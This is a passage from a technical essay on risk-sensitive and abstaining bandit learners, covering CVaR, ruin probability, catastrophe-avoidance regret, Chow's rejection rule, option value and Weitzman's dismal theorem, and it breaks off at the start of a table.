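The value at risk rises steadily down the table but stays finite in the last row, where the mean is infinite. CVaR is also infinite there, so using it instead of the mean does not avoid the problem. If losses are never negative, the 99 per cent CVaR is between 1 and 100 times the mean, so either both are finite or both are infinite. This equivalence also holds whenever gains have an upper limit.

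Entropic risk is (1/θ) × ln(mean of exp(θ × loss)), where θ is positive and a larger θ means greater aversion to risk. For a normally distributed loss, it equals the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. For the action that loses 1,000, it is about 2.4 with θ = 0.001 and about 381 with θ = 0.01, so the choice of θ can matter more than anything the learner observes. Entropic risk is also infinite for every row of the Pareto table because of the exponential.

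Other measures distort the probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles, gives small probabilities extra weight. If a probability p counts as √p, the Pareto loss with index 3 has a score of 3, and the one with index 1.5 has an infinite score even though its mean is 3. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves that, for a family of such measures, raising an action's mean reward by 1 changes its score by at most 2. The proof requires the integrals that define the score to be finite, which bounded rewards guarantee but a finite mean does not.

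### What risk-measure algorithms guarantee

Most algorithms for these measures keep the structure of UCB. Their regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the chosen action's risk minus the risk of the least risky action. Risk-LCB, which Tan and colleagues describe, takes each action once, estimates its risk from the observed outcomes and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It then takes the action with the lowest result. Its regret is logarithmic when rewards are sub-Gaussian and the risk measure is Lipschitz, here meaning that the measure differs between two distributions by at most L times the area between their cumulative distribution curves.

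The mean has L = 1, whereas the 99 per cent CVaR has L = 100, because it depends on only one outcome in a hundred. The main term of the regret bound is proportional to L², so it becomes 10,000 times larger. With σ = 1, the margin is at least 51,200/√n after n observations, so it cannot fall below 1 until n exceeds 2.6 billion. Tan and colleagues give tighter bounds for some smooth distributions, but the number of observations still grows as the inverse square of the tail fraction.

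A learner with a risk-averse objective can still explore aggressively. Risk-LCB tries every action once and scores each by the lowest risk consistent with the evidence, which is optimism under uncertainty. Cassel and colleagues use the larger of the usual UCB bonus and its square, so their learner explores more than an ordinary one in the early rounds. Their CVaR algorithm still has regret of order √T for sub-Gaussian rewards, or ln T under a further mild condition.

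Cassel and colleagues also distinguish the risk of one action from the risk of all the rewards the learner receives. With two rounds and a small worst fraction, CVaR is the smaller of the two rewards. The best second choice therefore depends on the first reward, and even a learner that knew every distribution might switch actions. Over a long horizon, staying with a single action becomes optimal for CVaR if every action has a finite mean loss.

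For other measures, a mixture of actions can remain better than any single action, however long the learner plays. Suppose the measure counts a probability p of a gain as √p. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 4 with probability 1/16 and 0 otherwise. Each scores 1, but using a fair coin to choose between them on every round scores about 1.26. *Risk-Sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı et al., 2025) gives algorithms that find the best mixture in such cases, with regret of order (ln T/T)^ν, where ν is a positive constant that depends on the measure.

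Many guarantees still depend on bounded rewards. Chang and Tan prove in *A Unifying Theory of Thompson Sampling for Continuous Risk-Averse Bandits* that a form of Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible regret for CVaR and several other measures when rewards take finitely many values in a bounded range. Their proof does not cover value at risk, which can jump when probabilities change slightly. If the chance of losing 1,000 rises from 0.99 to 1.01 per cent, the 99 per cent value at risk of the earlier action goes from −1 to 1,000.

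*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) avoids exploration by learning from records of past decisions, and judges each policy pessimistically. Its analysis measures the distance between two distributions as the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves. This works poorly for unbounded losses, because moving a probability of 0.001 from a loss of 0 to a loss of a billion opens a gap of only 0.001 but raises the mean loss by a million. The paper's conclusion notes that common risk measures satisfy its smoothness condition only when rewards are bounded, and leaves other distances to future work.

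The area between the curves does reflect such a change. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards*, use it to build confidence intervals for Lipschitz risk measures when rewards are heavy-tailed. They also prove the first gap-dependent lower bounds on regret for such measures. Their algorithm, DistLCB, matches those bounds as T grows, and an extension handles several risk measures at once. DistLCB does not need sub-Gaussian rewards, but like Risk-LCB it must take risky actions to learn which action is least risky.

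### Running out of reserves

The measures so far assume that the learner can continue whatever happens. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) drops that assumption. The learner starts with a budget B, adds each reward to it and must stop as soon as the total reaches zero or less. In a drug trial, an ethics committee might set B, while for an investor B is the money available.

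Suppose each reward is −1, 0 or 1. If the learner starts with a budget of B and always takes the same action, its probability of eventual ruin is (P(−1)/P(1))^B, or 1 if losses are at least as likely as gains. Minimising this probability can favour a different action from maximising the mean reward. For example, suppose action X yields 1 with probability 0.1, −1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, while action Y yields 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Y has the higher mean, 0.2 against 0.09, but with a budget of 5 its probability of ruin is about 13 per cent, against 1 in 100,000 for X. A learner that knew these figures would build up its reserves with X before switching to Y.

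A learner that does not know which action is good has to risk some of its budget finding out. Riou and colleagues define a family of policies, EXPLOIT, that divide the budget among the actions and stop taking an action once it has lost its share. Ruin happens only if every action would exhaust its share, so the probability of ruin is the product of the probabilities that each action would do so. Suppose the budget is 10 and the actions are B and a second action that loses more often than it gains. B would exhaust its share with probability 0.13 and the second action with probability 1, so the probability of ruin is about 13 per cent. A learner that knew which action was good would face a probability of 1.7 per cent. No policy can have a lower probability of ruin than EXPLOIT on one problem without having a higher one on another.

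No policy can achieve sublinear regret on every problem. The probability of early ruin does not shrink as the horizon T grows, and a ruined learner loses all its later rewards, an amount proportional to T. Riou and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat on some problems without doing worse on others. Their solution, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, starts by following EXPLOIT. Each time its reserves pass another multiple of B² ln T, it treats that multiple as a new budget and explores more freely. With a budget B of 10 and a million rounds, the first multiple is about 1,400.

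The probability of ruin is defined for any reward distribution, even one without a mean. But the guarantees for EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE assume rewards of −1, 0 or 1, so the learner's reserves can fall by at most 1 per round. With unbounded losses, one round can exhaust any budget. Suppose a learner with reserves of 1,000 faces a Pareto loss on each of 1,000 rounds. The chance that at least one loss exceeds 1,000 is about 3 per cent for a tail index of 1.5 and about 98 per cent for an index of 0.8. Dividing the budget into shares would not help, because a single loss can exceed its share.

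### Adding risks and multiplying survival chances

When a single catastrophe ends everything, there is no reserve to track, so the natural measure is the probability of avoiding it. Plaut and colleagues define the payoff on each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

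Adding up the same risks can be badly misleading. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent on each of T = 10,000 rounds. The total is 100, which is √T, and a learner whose total risk grew as √T would have sublinear regret. But its chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^(−44). The table shows what happens at two horizons if the risk per round shrinks at different rates as T grows.

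| Risk per round | Total risk, T = 10,000 | Survival | Total risk, T = 1,000,000 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 100 | 2 × 10^(−44) | 1,000 | 3 × 10^(−435) |
| 1/T | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1/T^1.5 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the first row, the average risk per round goes to zero and so does the chance of survival. Survival becomes nearly certain only in the last row, where the total risk goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, meaning total regret that goes to zero as T grows, and reach it with the help of a mentor. The geometric mean of the payoffs would not be enough, because in the 1 per cent example it stays at 0.99 however long the run lasts.

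When the total risk is small, adding the risks per round gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the chances of survival. The chance of catastrophe over a run is never more than the sum of the risks per round, so if that sum is subconstant, the chance of survival approaches 1. The important requirement is that the total tend to zero, and Plaut and colleagues prove the same subconstant bound for the ordinary sum.

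They define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's, so it is informative only if the mentor is safe. If the mentor runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe on each of 10,000 rounds, a learner that causes one immediately has a regret of only 2 × 10^(−44). Regret also doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe is or how much useful work the learner does.

### Risk-sensitive methods that minimise expected regret

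Liaw and Plaut call their method risk-sensitive, but its stated objective is sublinear expected regret, with no variance term, percentile or limit on the probability of a large loss. Under this objective, a certain loss of 2 counts the same as a 0.002 probability of losing 1,000.

In the model, the noise around each mean reward is sub-Gaussian, so the danger comes from not knowing the mean itself, which may be hugely negative at an unfamiliar input. Unless expected losses are bounded, even a risk-neutral learner has to be cautious there.

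CVaR addresses the risk from the spread of an action's outcomes when the learner knows or is estimating their distribution. It does not specify what the learner should assume about an action it has never tried. A designer considering a method described as risk-sensitive therefore needs to check both what it minimises and how it explores. Risk-LCB explores optimistically despite its risk-averse objective, while Liaw and Plaut's learner combines cautious exploration with a risk-neutral objective.

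### Matching the measure to the loss

Expected regret suits losses that are small compared with the whole run and simply add up, such as missed clicks or minor repairs. If there will be only one run, as in a clinical trial, a somewhat higher expected regret is worth accepting to make a very bad run less likely. Mean-variance suits cases where unpredictability is itself harmful.

When losses can be large, the choice of risk measure depends on who bears the extreme ones. A firm whose insurer pays everything above a fixed amount can reasonably use value at risk, because losses beyond that point cost it nothing more. Value at risk is unsuitable for the insurer, which pays those losses, and CVaR is a better choice if the mean claim is finite. Entropic risk makes sense when harm grows much faster than the loss and some physical or contractual limit keeps the expected exponential of the loss finite.

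The probability of ruin is a suitable measure when losses drain a reserve that later gains can refill. The product of survival chances is better when later gains cannot make up for a loss, as with a death. Neither measure works alone for a learner that may abstain, because it can score perfectly on both by never acting. A designer can instead maximise expected reward subject to a limit on the chance of catastrophe, as long as the limit covers the whole period of use. A limit of 1 per cent over 10,000 rounds allows a chance of about one in a million per round.

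## Setting what declining to act costs and what it teaches

The penalty for declining determines how cautious a learner should be. The learner will decline tasks it could do well if the penalty is too small, and take risks it should have avoided if it is too large. The designer also has to decide what feedback the learner receives after declining, because without any feedback it cannot find out whether declining was right.

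### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine that reads printed characters on cheques should refuse to read one. He returned to the question in 1970, and Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the most likely answer is right with probability p, then

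expected cost of answering = 1 − p,
cost of declining = c.

The machine should therefore answer if its chance of error, 1 − p, is below c, and decline if it is above c. With c = 0.05, it reads a character only when its chance of being right is at least 95 per cent.

For other costs, Chow replaces c with the extra cost of declining divided by the extra cost of a wrong answer, both measured relative to a right answer. If a misread cheque costs 1,000, a manual inspection costs 1 and a correct reading costs nothing, the threshold is 0.001. The threshold falls as errors become more costly, so the machine should accept a smaller chance of error.

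The threshold is also the rate at which further rejections remove errors. With a threshold of 0.05, sending another 100 borderline characters to an inspector prevents about 5 errors, and the machine would have read the other 95 correctly. Chow used this relation to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. The calculation works only if the machine's probabilities are right, so he suggested comparing the calculated error rate with the measured one to test the model that produced them.

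With two possible answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so the machine never declines if the penalty for declining is above 1/2. Many later models keep this penalty below 1/2 even with more possible answers. Declining is then strictly better whenever the chance of being right is less than half, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

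The same comparison works for losses of any size. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule that a learner should answer if the expected loss of the best answer is below the loss assigned to declining. If that expected loss is infinite, the learner should decline whenever declining has a finite loss. But the rule requires the relevant probabilities, and a learner that has to estimate them needs to see outcomes.

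### A fixed reward or a fixed regret

Chow assigns abstention a fixed loss c, which is equivalent to a fixed reward of −c. The regret from abstaining still depends on the best alternative. Suppose a doctor can always fall back on a standard drug that scores 0.6. Declining to use a new drug then has a regret of 0.3 if the best new drug scores 0.9, and none if the best scores 0.5.

The alternative to fixing the reward for declining is to fix its regret, so that declining always leaves the learner the same amount c behind the best action. This would fit the case of a doctor who pays an insurer a premium of c to make up any shortfall from the best drug. Declining is then never the best choice, whereas with a fixed reward it may be the best choice on every round.

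Liaw and Plaut fix the reward for declining at 0. In their model the reward for committing is at most 1, so declining adds at most 1 to regret in any round, while committing can add any amount. This is a strong reason to decline when in doubt, but a learner that always declines still has linear regret if committing is often worthwhile.

### How abstention speeds up prediction

Abstaining can help a learner even when errors cause only small losses. In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) studied a learner that hears N experts predict 0 or 1 on each round. The learner then either makes its own prediction, losing 1 if it is wrong, or abstains and loses c, where c is below 1/2. It sees the outcome whether or not it abstains. Its regret is its expected total loss minus the number of mistakes the best expert makes.

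The learner proceeds as follows:

1. Give each expert a weight of exp(−ηm), where m is the number of mistakes the expert has made and η, the learning rate, is 2(1 − 2c).
2. Find the answer with more weight behind it, and call its share of the weight s.
3. Abstain with probability 2(1 − s), and otherwise give that answer.
4. Observe the outcome, update the weights and return to step 2.

The learner always abstains if the experts are evenly split and never does if they all agree. Suppose 80 per cent of the weight is on answer 1 and c is 0.4. A learner that cannot abstain might follow one expert, drawn at random by weight. Its expected loss is then 0.2 if 1 is correct and 0.8 otherwise. The abstaining learner declines with probability 0.4 and otherwise answers 1, which lowers the expected loss to 0.16 and 0.76 respectively. In general, being able to abstain reduces the expected loss by (1 −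 2c) times the minority's share of the weight, whichever side is right.

This saving lets the learner use a higher learning rate. With a high rate, the learner abandons poor experts quickly but overreacts to chance, and the term ηT/8 in the standard regret bound, ln N/η + ηT/8, accounts for that overreaction. At the learning rate in step 1, the saving from abstention offsets this term completely, so regret is at most ln N/(2(1 − 2c)) regardless of the number of rounds. With ten experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,073 without abstention, 58 with an abstention cost of 0.49, and less than 6 with a cost of 0.4. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor when c is between 1/4 and 1/2.

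The randomness in step 3 is necessary because the guarantee covers any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's method. If the learner never randomises, such an opponent can force a regret of at least cT/2.

Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, found a similar benefit in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Letting the learner abstain at a controlled penalty exponentially reduces the number of labels it needs, without the usual assumption that nearly 50-50 cases are rare. The learner can decline these cases instead of requesting many labels to settle them.

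The speed-up depends on what the learner sees. In *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), the experts can abstain too, and a learner that abstains does not see the outcome. It then knows only the losses of the experts that also abstained, which are all c. Neu and Zhivotovskiy note that the paper's guarantees are only of order √(T log N), the same as without abstention, and that it is unclear whether its methods could do better.

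Sometimes the learner sees the outcome only when it declines, because a slower, more reliable process then takes over. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) compare such a learner with the classifier that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, their learner makes at most about T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) more abstentions than that classifier over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, μ = 1/2 gives about 1,000 of each, while μ = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 extra abstentions. They prove that this trade-off is tight. The extra abstentions give the learner information, so a learner that declines too rarely will not learn when it is wrong.

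### Trying an action without accepting its reward

In a bandit problem, the learner normally has to accept an action's reward to see it. In *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang, Jin and Tan, 2024), the learner chooses one of K actions on each round and also decides whether to abstain. It sees the action's reward either way, but if it abstains it receives a fixed amount instead. For example, an advertiser who pays a platform for each purchase rather than each click avoids the risk of paying for clicks that don't lead to a purchase, but still sees how often the platform's visitors buy. Rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and their means can be any real numbers.

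In the fixed-regret setting, abstaining adds c to the regret whichever action the learner tries. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling:

1. Try each action once, abstaining on round t if √(K/t) is at least c.
2. Score each action. With probability 1/K, the score is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the action's average reward, with variance 1/n after n trials. Otherwise it is the average itself.
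3. Choose the action with the highest score.
4. Abstain if another action's lower confidence bound exceeds the chosen action's average by at least c, or if √(K/t) is at least c. Accept the reward otherwise.
5. Update the chosen action's average and return to step 2.

An action's lower confidence bound is its average minus √((6 ln t + 2 ln max(c, 1))/n). When one action's bound exceeds the chosen action's average by c or more, the chosen action is very probably at least c worse than the best, so abstaining loses less than accepting its reward. The condition on √(K/t) does not depend on the rewards. It makes the learner abstain early, when it cannot yet distinguish actions whose means are close together.

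Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven actions, one with a mean of 1 and six with a mean of 0.7, with a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining. The learner abstains on every round through round 700 because √(7/t) is at least 0.1 until then. If the best action has had 9,000 trials by round 10,000 and the averages match the true means, that action's lower confidence bound is about 0.92. This is 0.22 above the average of an inferior action, so the learner abstains whenever it tries one.

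As T grows, regret divided by ln T tends to

2 × sum over inferior actions of min(gap, c)/gap².

With six gaps of 0.3, regret divided by ln T approaches 2 × 6 × 0.1/0.09, or about 13.3, compared with 2 × 6/0.3, or 40, without abstention. Each inferior action still needs about 22.2 ln T trials, but abstention means that each trial adds 0.1 to the regret instead of 0.3. Yang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem. In their simulations, the regret came close to the limiting curve as T increased.

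### The threshold at √(K/T)

In the fixed-regret problem, each abstention adds regret c, so a learner that abstains on all T rounds has regret cT. Without abstention, the best worst-case regret with K actions is of order √(KT). These two quantities are equal when c = √(K/T), which is about 0.026 for seven actions and 10,000 rounds. Always abstaining gives the best worst-case regret when c is below this value. When c is above it, abstention doesn't improve the order of the worst-case regret, though it can still reduce regret on particular problems. Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order min(√(KT), cT), apart from a term equal to the sum of the gaps.

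Guarding against the worst case can hurt performance considerably on an easier problem. The table shows how the algorithm's behaviour changes with the penalty for abstaining when there are seven actions, six of which have a gap of 0.3.

| Price c | Limit of regret divided by ln T | Opening rounds with constant abstention | Regret over those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 70,000 | 700 |
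| 0.1 | 13.3 | 700 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 26.7 | 175 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 77 | 23 |
| 1 | 40 | 7 | 7 |

With c = 0.01, the learner has a regret of 700 after 70,000 rounds. A learner that never abstains would have a regret of only about 446, as estimated from the limiting formula. The option to abstain at such a low c increases regret over this horizon because the learner keeps abstaining long after it could have identified the best action.

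In the fixed-reward setting, the learner receives a reward of c when it abstains, and its regret is measured against the larger of c and the best mean reward. It can choose actions with any algorithm that is optimal for ordinary bandits, and it abstains if the chosen action's average reward so far is at most c. Unlike the rule in the fixed-regret setting, this one doesn't require knowing the best action's mean reward.

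When the best mean is 1, the others are 0.7 and c = 0.9, regret divided by ln T again tends to 13.3. The limit is 40 if c is 0.5, because even the inferior actions are better than abstaining. It is 0 if c is 1 or more, because the learner no longer has to tell the actions apart. Abstention does not help with the worst-case regret of order √(KT) for any value of c, because the means could all lie well above c. There is therefore no threshold like the one at √(K/T).

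Liaw and Plaut describe this line of work as abstention with bounded rewards and say that it does not deal with irreparable errors. Yang and colleagues allow mean rewards of any size, but their worst-case bounds include the sum of the gaps, a term they say the literature usually treats as negligible. If one gap is a million, that term can dominate the regret.

Whether the learner suffers such a loss depends on when the algorithm abstains. In the fixed-regret setting with c at most 1, the learner abstains on the first trial of every action, so discovering the terrible one adds only c to its regret. With seven actions and c = 2, it abstains only on round 1 and would probably lose the full million. The fixed-reward algorithm always accepts the first reward from each action. A designer worried about large losses could change both algorithms to abstain on the first trial of every action. For each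 action, this would add at most c to the regret in the fixed-regret setting, or the difference between the best mean and c in the fixed-reward setting.

### When declining teaches nothing

All these gains require the learner to see the reward it declined. If abstaining were an extra action that revealed nothing about the others, the long-run regret in the example would return to 40 ln T, whatever the value of c. Yang and colleagues remark that abstaining without seeing the reward is equivalent to skipping the round, which makes their model trivial. The learner would lose c and face the same choice in the next round with the same evidence.

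This is clearest when abstaining incurs a fixed regret. If abstaining instead earns a fixed reward c and reveals nothing about the other actions, the problem is an ordinary bandit with one additional action whose reward is known. Abstaining is best on every round if c is higher than the mean reward of every other action, but the learner still has to take the risky actions to find out whether they are worse.

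Liaw and Plaut's learner also gets no feedback when it abstains, but its problem is not trivial because the inputs differ between rounds. The learner can abstain on one input and still learn from another, and the Lipschitz condition lets it apply what it learns to nearby inputs.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, the reward for committing changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the reward at 0 is known to be at least 0.5. At an input of 2 the reward might be as low as −1.5, so the learner declines. At the next input, 0.5, the reward must be at least 0, so the learner can commit. If more inputs arrive near 0.5 and the learner finds that the reward there is about 1, then the reward must be at least about 0 at 1.5 and at least about −0.5 at 2. The lower bound at 2 has risen by about 1 even though the learner has never committed there.

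The learner also sees each input before it declines, so it can count how often unfamiliar cases occur, but it does not find out how much reward it missed on them. If every input is far from the familiar ones, the learner has no safe trial to generalise from, and declining again teaches it nothing about committing.

### Defaults that are not safe

Liaw and Plaut assume that the learner can always abstain safely. In surgery, whether this is true depends on timing. A surgical robot can decline to operate before the first incision with little harm, but stopping halfway may injure the patient. Similarly, a self-driving car can refuse to start a journey more safely than it can stop in a motorway lane.

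Suppose a robot continuing an operation has a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, so its expected loss is 20. If declining beforehand loses 1, the robot should decline. If stopping halfway loses 100, it should continue. A designer who scores every refusal as 0 would make the robot stop halfway, adding 80 to its expected loss. The mistake would not appear in the robot's calculated regret, which would count the stop as a loss of 0.

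If the default's reward is known, setting it to 0 is only a convention, because subtracting that reward from the rewards of both choices makes the default 0 again. The penalty for abstaining can also depend on the situation, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate penalty for each input. Yang and colleagues' fixed-regret results also extend to a penalty that differs between actions, or to a random penalty with a known mean.

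Liaw and Plaut's guarantee carries over only if the reward for committing minus the reward for stopping satisfies their conditions. If the reward for committing changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the reward for stopping by at most 3, the difference changes by at most 5, so it is still Lipschitz. The difference must also have an upper limit and be positive at the familiar input. If stopping can be arbitrarily bad, the difference has no upper limit, and a single refusal can lose any amount of reward.

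A default with an unknown reward is harder to deal with, because the learner can only find out the reward by abstaining. If either choice might be catastrophic and the learner has no evidence about which, it has no cautious option and can only guess, as in the heaven and hell example.

If declining is dangerous only after an operation has started, the designer can treat the whole operation as one round and let the learner decline beforehand. The reward for starting must then include the loss from any later stop. Suppose a robot's completed operations are worth 4 on average, but 5 per cent of operations have to stop halfway and lose 100 each. Starting is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100, or −1.2, so the robot should decline if it can do so beforehand for a reward of 0. Once it has started, that reward is no longer available, and it should stop only if continuing would be worse than losing 100.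 A fixed reward for declining also leaves out anything the learner gains by waiting, such as the chance to decide later with better information.

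## Deciding whether refusal is justified by what one believes

Chow's rule compares expected losses, which depend on what the learner believes. A learner may refuse because it expects to know more later, because it thinks an act could lead to an unlimited loss, or because it distrusts its own probabilities and plans for the worst case. Each reason justifies refusal only under certain conditions, which a bandit learner often does not meet.

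### Waiting for better information

Suppose an act that cannot be undone gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the learner can give up 1 unit of reward to find out first which outcome would occur, it will act only in the good case, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. It should therefore wait, even though acting now has a positive expected reward and the learner is not averse to risk.

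Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this argument into environmental economics, and Henry developed it in the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate it for a planner who can develop a tract of wild land now or later. Development is irreversible, and the planner does not yet know the later benefits of developing or preserving the land. The option value of waiting is

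mean value of the better choice once the truth is known − mean value of the choice that looks better now.

In the example, the option value is 9 − 4 = 5, which is the most reward the learner should give up for the information. Option value is never negative, because a planner who knows the truth can always make the same choice as one who doesn't.

One of Fisher and Hanemann's examples is a perennial relative of maize that grows in a remote part of Mexico and might yield a cheaper crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, they estimate the land's expected future benefits at $3.11 billion if developed and $0.76 billion if preserved, yet the option value is still $0.33 billion. The planner should therefore wait unless the immediate benefits of developing the land exceed those of preserving it by at least $0.33 billion.

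A positive option value does not by itself justify waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that one waits, from the net value of waiting. In the example, the value of learning is 5 and the net value of waiting is 4, because waiting reduces the reward by 1. If waiting reduced the reward by 6, the learner should act at once for 4 instead of waiting for 9 − 6 = 3.

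If waiting brings no information, there is no reason to wait, just as there was no reason to abstain without feedback. Waiting is then worth 4 − 1 = 3, less than acting now, and refusing for good is worth 0. The OECD therefore applies this kind of reasoning in cost-benefit analysis only when there is an opportunity to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns as much whether or not development goes ahead. This suits their example, since botanists can study the plant without ploughing up its habitat. But a bandit learner usually learns about an act only by taking it. If it could try the act at a hundredth of full scale and learn the truth, it would expect 0.04 from the trial and 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91 afterwards. The total is 8.95, so the trial is better than giving up 1 to wait.

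Repetition strengthens the case for a trial. If the learner faces the same act 100 times and the reward is the same each time, it can try once and continue only if the reward is good. The expected value of doing this is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 50 = 895, whereas a learner that always refuses gets nothing. Option value therefore supports refusal only when a bad trial would do lasting harm and the learner will get the information another way, such as from safer inputs nearby or from a mentor.

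### When a tiny chance forbids every act

Unlimited losses can justify refusal even when the learner has nothing to gain by waiting. The St Petersburg game is an eighteenth-century puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected prize. The earlier action, which loses 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, is the same gamble with losses in place of prizes. Suppose another action gains 1 but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to this losing gamble instead. That chance makes the expected loss infinite, so a learner that maximises expected reward must refuse. It would also have to refuse if the gain were a billion or the probability were 10^(−100).

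The same reasoning applies to any action that the learner thinks could set off the lottery, however unlikely that is. If the learner gives every action even a tiny probability of doing so, it can never act.

Abstaining helps only if the default is free of the same risk. If the default could also lead to the lottery, both choices have an expected reward of minus infinity, and the difference between them is undefined, even if acting is a million times more likely to lead to the lottery.

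Some of these comparisons can still be made. If the same disaster would strike in the same circumstances whatever the learner did, it cancels out when the learner compares the two choices case by case. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of asteroids. If no policy can prevent the worst impacts, they don't affect which policy to choose.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

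The lottery looks contrived, but Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a similar infinity can arise from standard statistical methods. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let Y be its natural logarithm. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level. The argument then runs as follows:

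1. The mean of Y is known, but its spread, s, is not.
2. Before seeing any data, society gives s a probability density proportional to s^(−k), a form that does not depend on the units of measurement. It then updates this on n observations.
3. Some uncertainty about s always remains, and averaging over it fattens the tails of the prediction for Y. If Y is normal for any given s, the prediction is a Student-t distribution, whose density falls only as |Y|^(−(n+k)).
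4. As Y falls, the value of an extra unit of consumption, e^(−ηY), grows exponentially.
5. Exponential growth eventually outweighs any power, so the expected value of one sure extra unit in the future is infinite.

The result holds for every finite number of observations, because extreme events are so rare that data can't show how likely they are. A learner that estimated the spread of the logarithm of its own losses in this way would likewise have an infinite expected loss from acting, however many harmless trials it had seen.

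The infinity comes from very remote outcomes. If the density falls as |Y|^(−100) and η is 2, the density times the value of an extra unit of consumption shrinks until Y falls to −50, where consumption is about 2 × 10^(−22) of today's level. The product grows only below that point. Nobody has data on such outcomes, so the result depends on what one assumes about them.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, shows how strongly the result depends on the assumption in step 2. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives s an exponential distribution, which gives the prediction for Y thin tails. Weitzman accepts that such a prior can make the answer finite, but replies that the answer may still be enormous and will depend heavily on the prior.

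Nordhaus objects that the infinity requires strong aversion to risk as well as fat tails. If the probability that consumption falls below a fraction c is proportional to c^a, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only if η is at least a. From ten-year changes in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimates that a is about 4.2 for large declines. He concludes that no tail in the historical data is fat enough for the theorem. But his estimate for declines of more than 70 per cent is about 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75. At that value the expectation would be infinite with η = 3, a common choice in economics. Nordhaus sets the threshold for η one unit higher because he uses the exponent of the cumulative probability as if it were the exponent of the density.

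### When every policy has an infinite expected loss

Other critics, whose arguments Millner reviews, point out that an infinite value for the first extra unit does not mean that society should give up everything. Once society has transferred some sure amount to the future, future consumption cannot fall below that amount, so further units have finite value. The best transfer is therefore some, but not all, of what society has.

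Millner doubts that any climate policy can guarantee such a transfer, so he lets policy change the probabilities instead. In one version, consumption falls as T^(−2) for large warming T, and the density of T falls as T^(−g). Expected welfare is finite only if g is greater than 1 + 2(η − 1). There are three cases:

- If every policy makes g large enough, all expectations are finite and the usual comparison works.
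- If only strict policies do, the choice is among those, even if they are expensive.
- If no policy does, expected welfare is minus infinity for all of them, and expected utility cannot rank them.

A simple model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2, so welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5. If η is 2 and no policy can thin the tail, the third case applies.

One way to rank the policies even then is to ignore warming above some limit, find the best policy, and see how that policy changes as the limit rises. In Millner's model, if it converges, it converges to giving up all present consumption.

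For a learner that may abstain, a default with a known reward is like the sure transfer, because it gives at least one choice a finite value. If the default also carries a chance of unlimited loss, the learner is in Millner's third case.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

The usual remedy is to limit how much utility any outcome can have. Menger showed in 1934 that expected utility can rank every possible gamble only if utility is bounded. As Millner recounts, one can construct a version of the St Petersburg game for any unbounded utility function by making the prizes grow fast enough.

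In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) applies the remedy to Weitzman's problem. He argues that an extra unit of consumption may be worth a great deal to people close to starvation, but not an infinite amount. His example compares a fat-tailed Pareto distribution of warming with a thin-tailed exponential one, each with about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. With warming of T, consumption is 1/(1 + T) of today's level, and η is 2. The table shows the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, measured in units of today's consumption, if that value stops rising once consumption falls below a floor.

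| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Fat-tailed warming | Thin-tailed warming |
|---|---|---|
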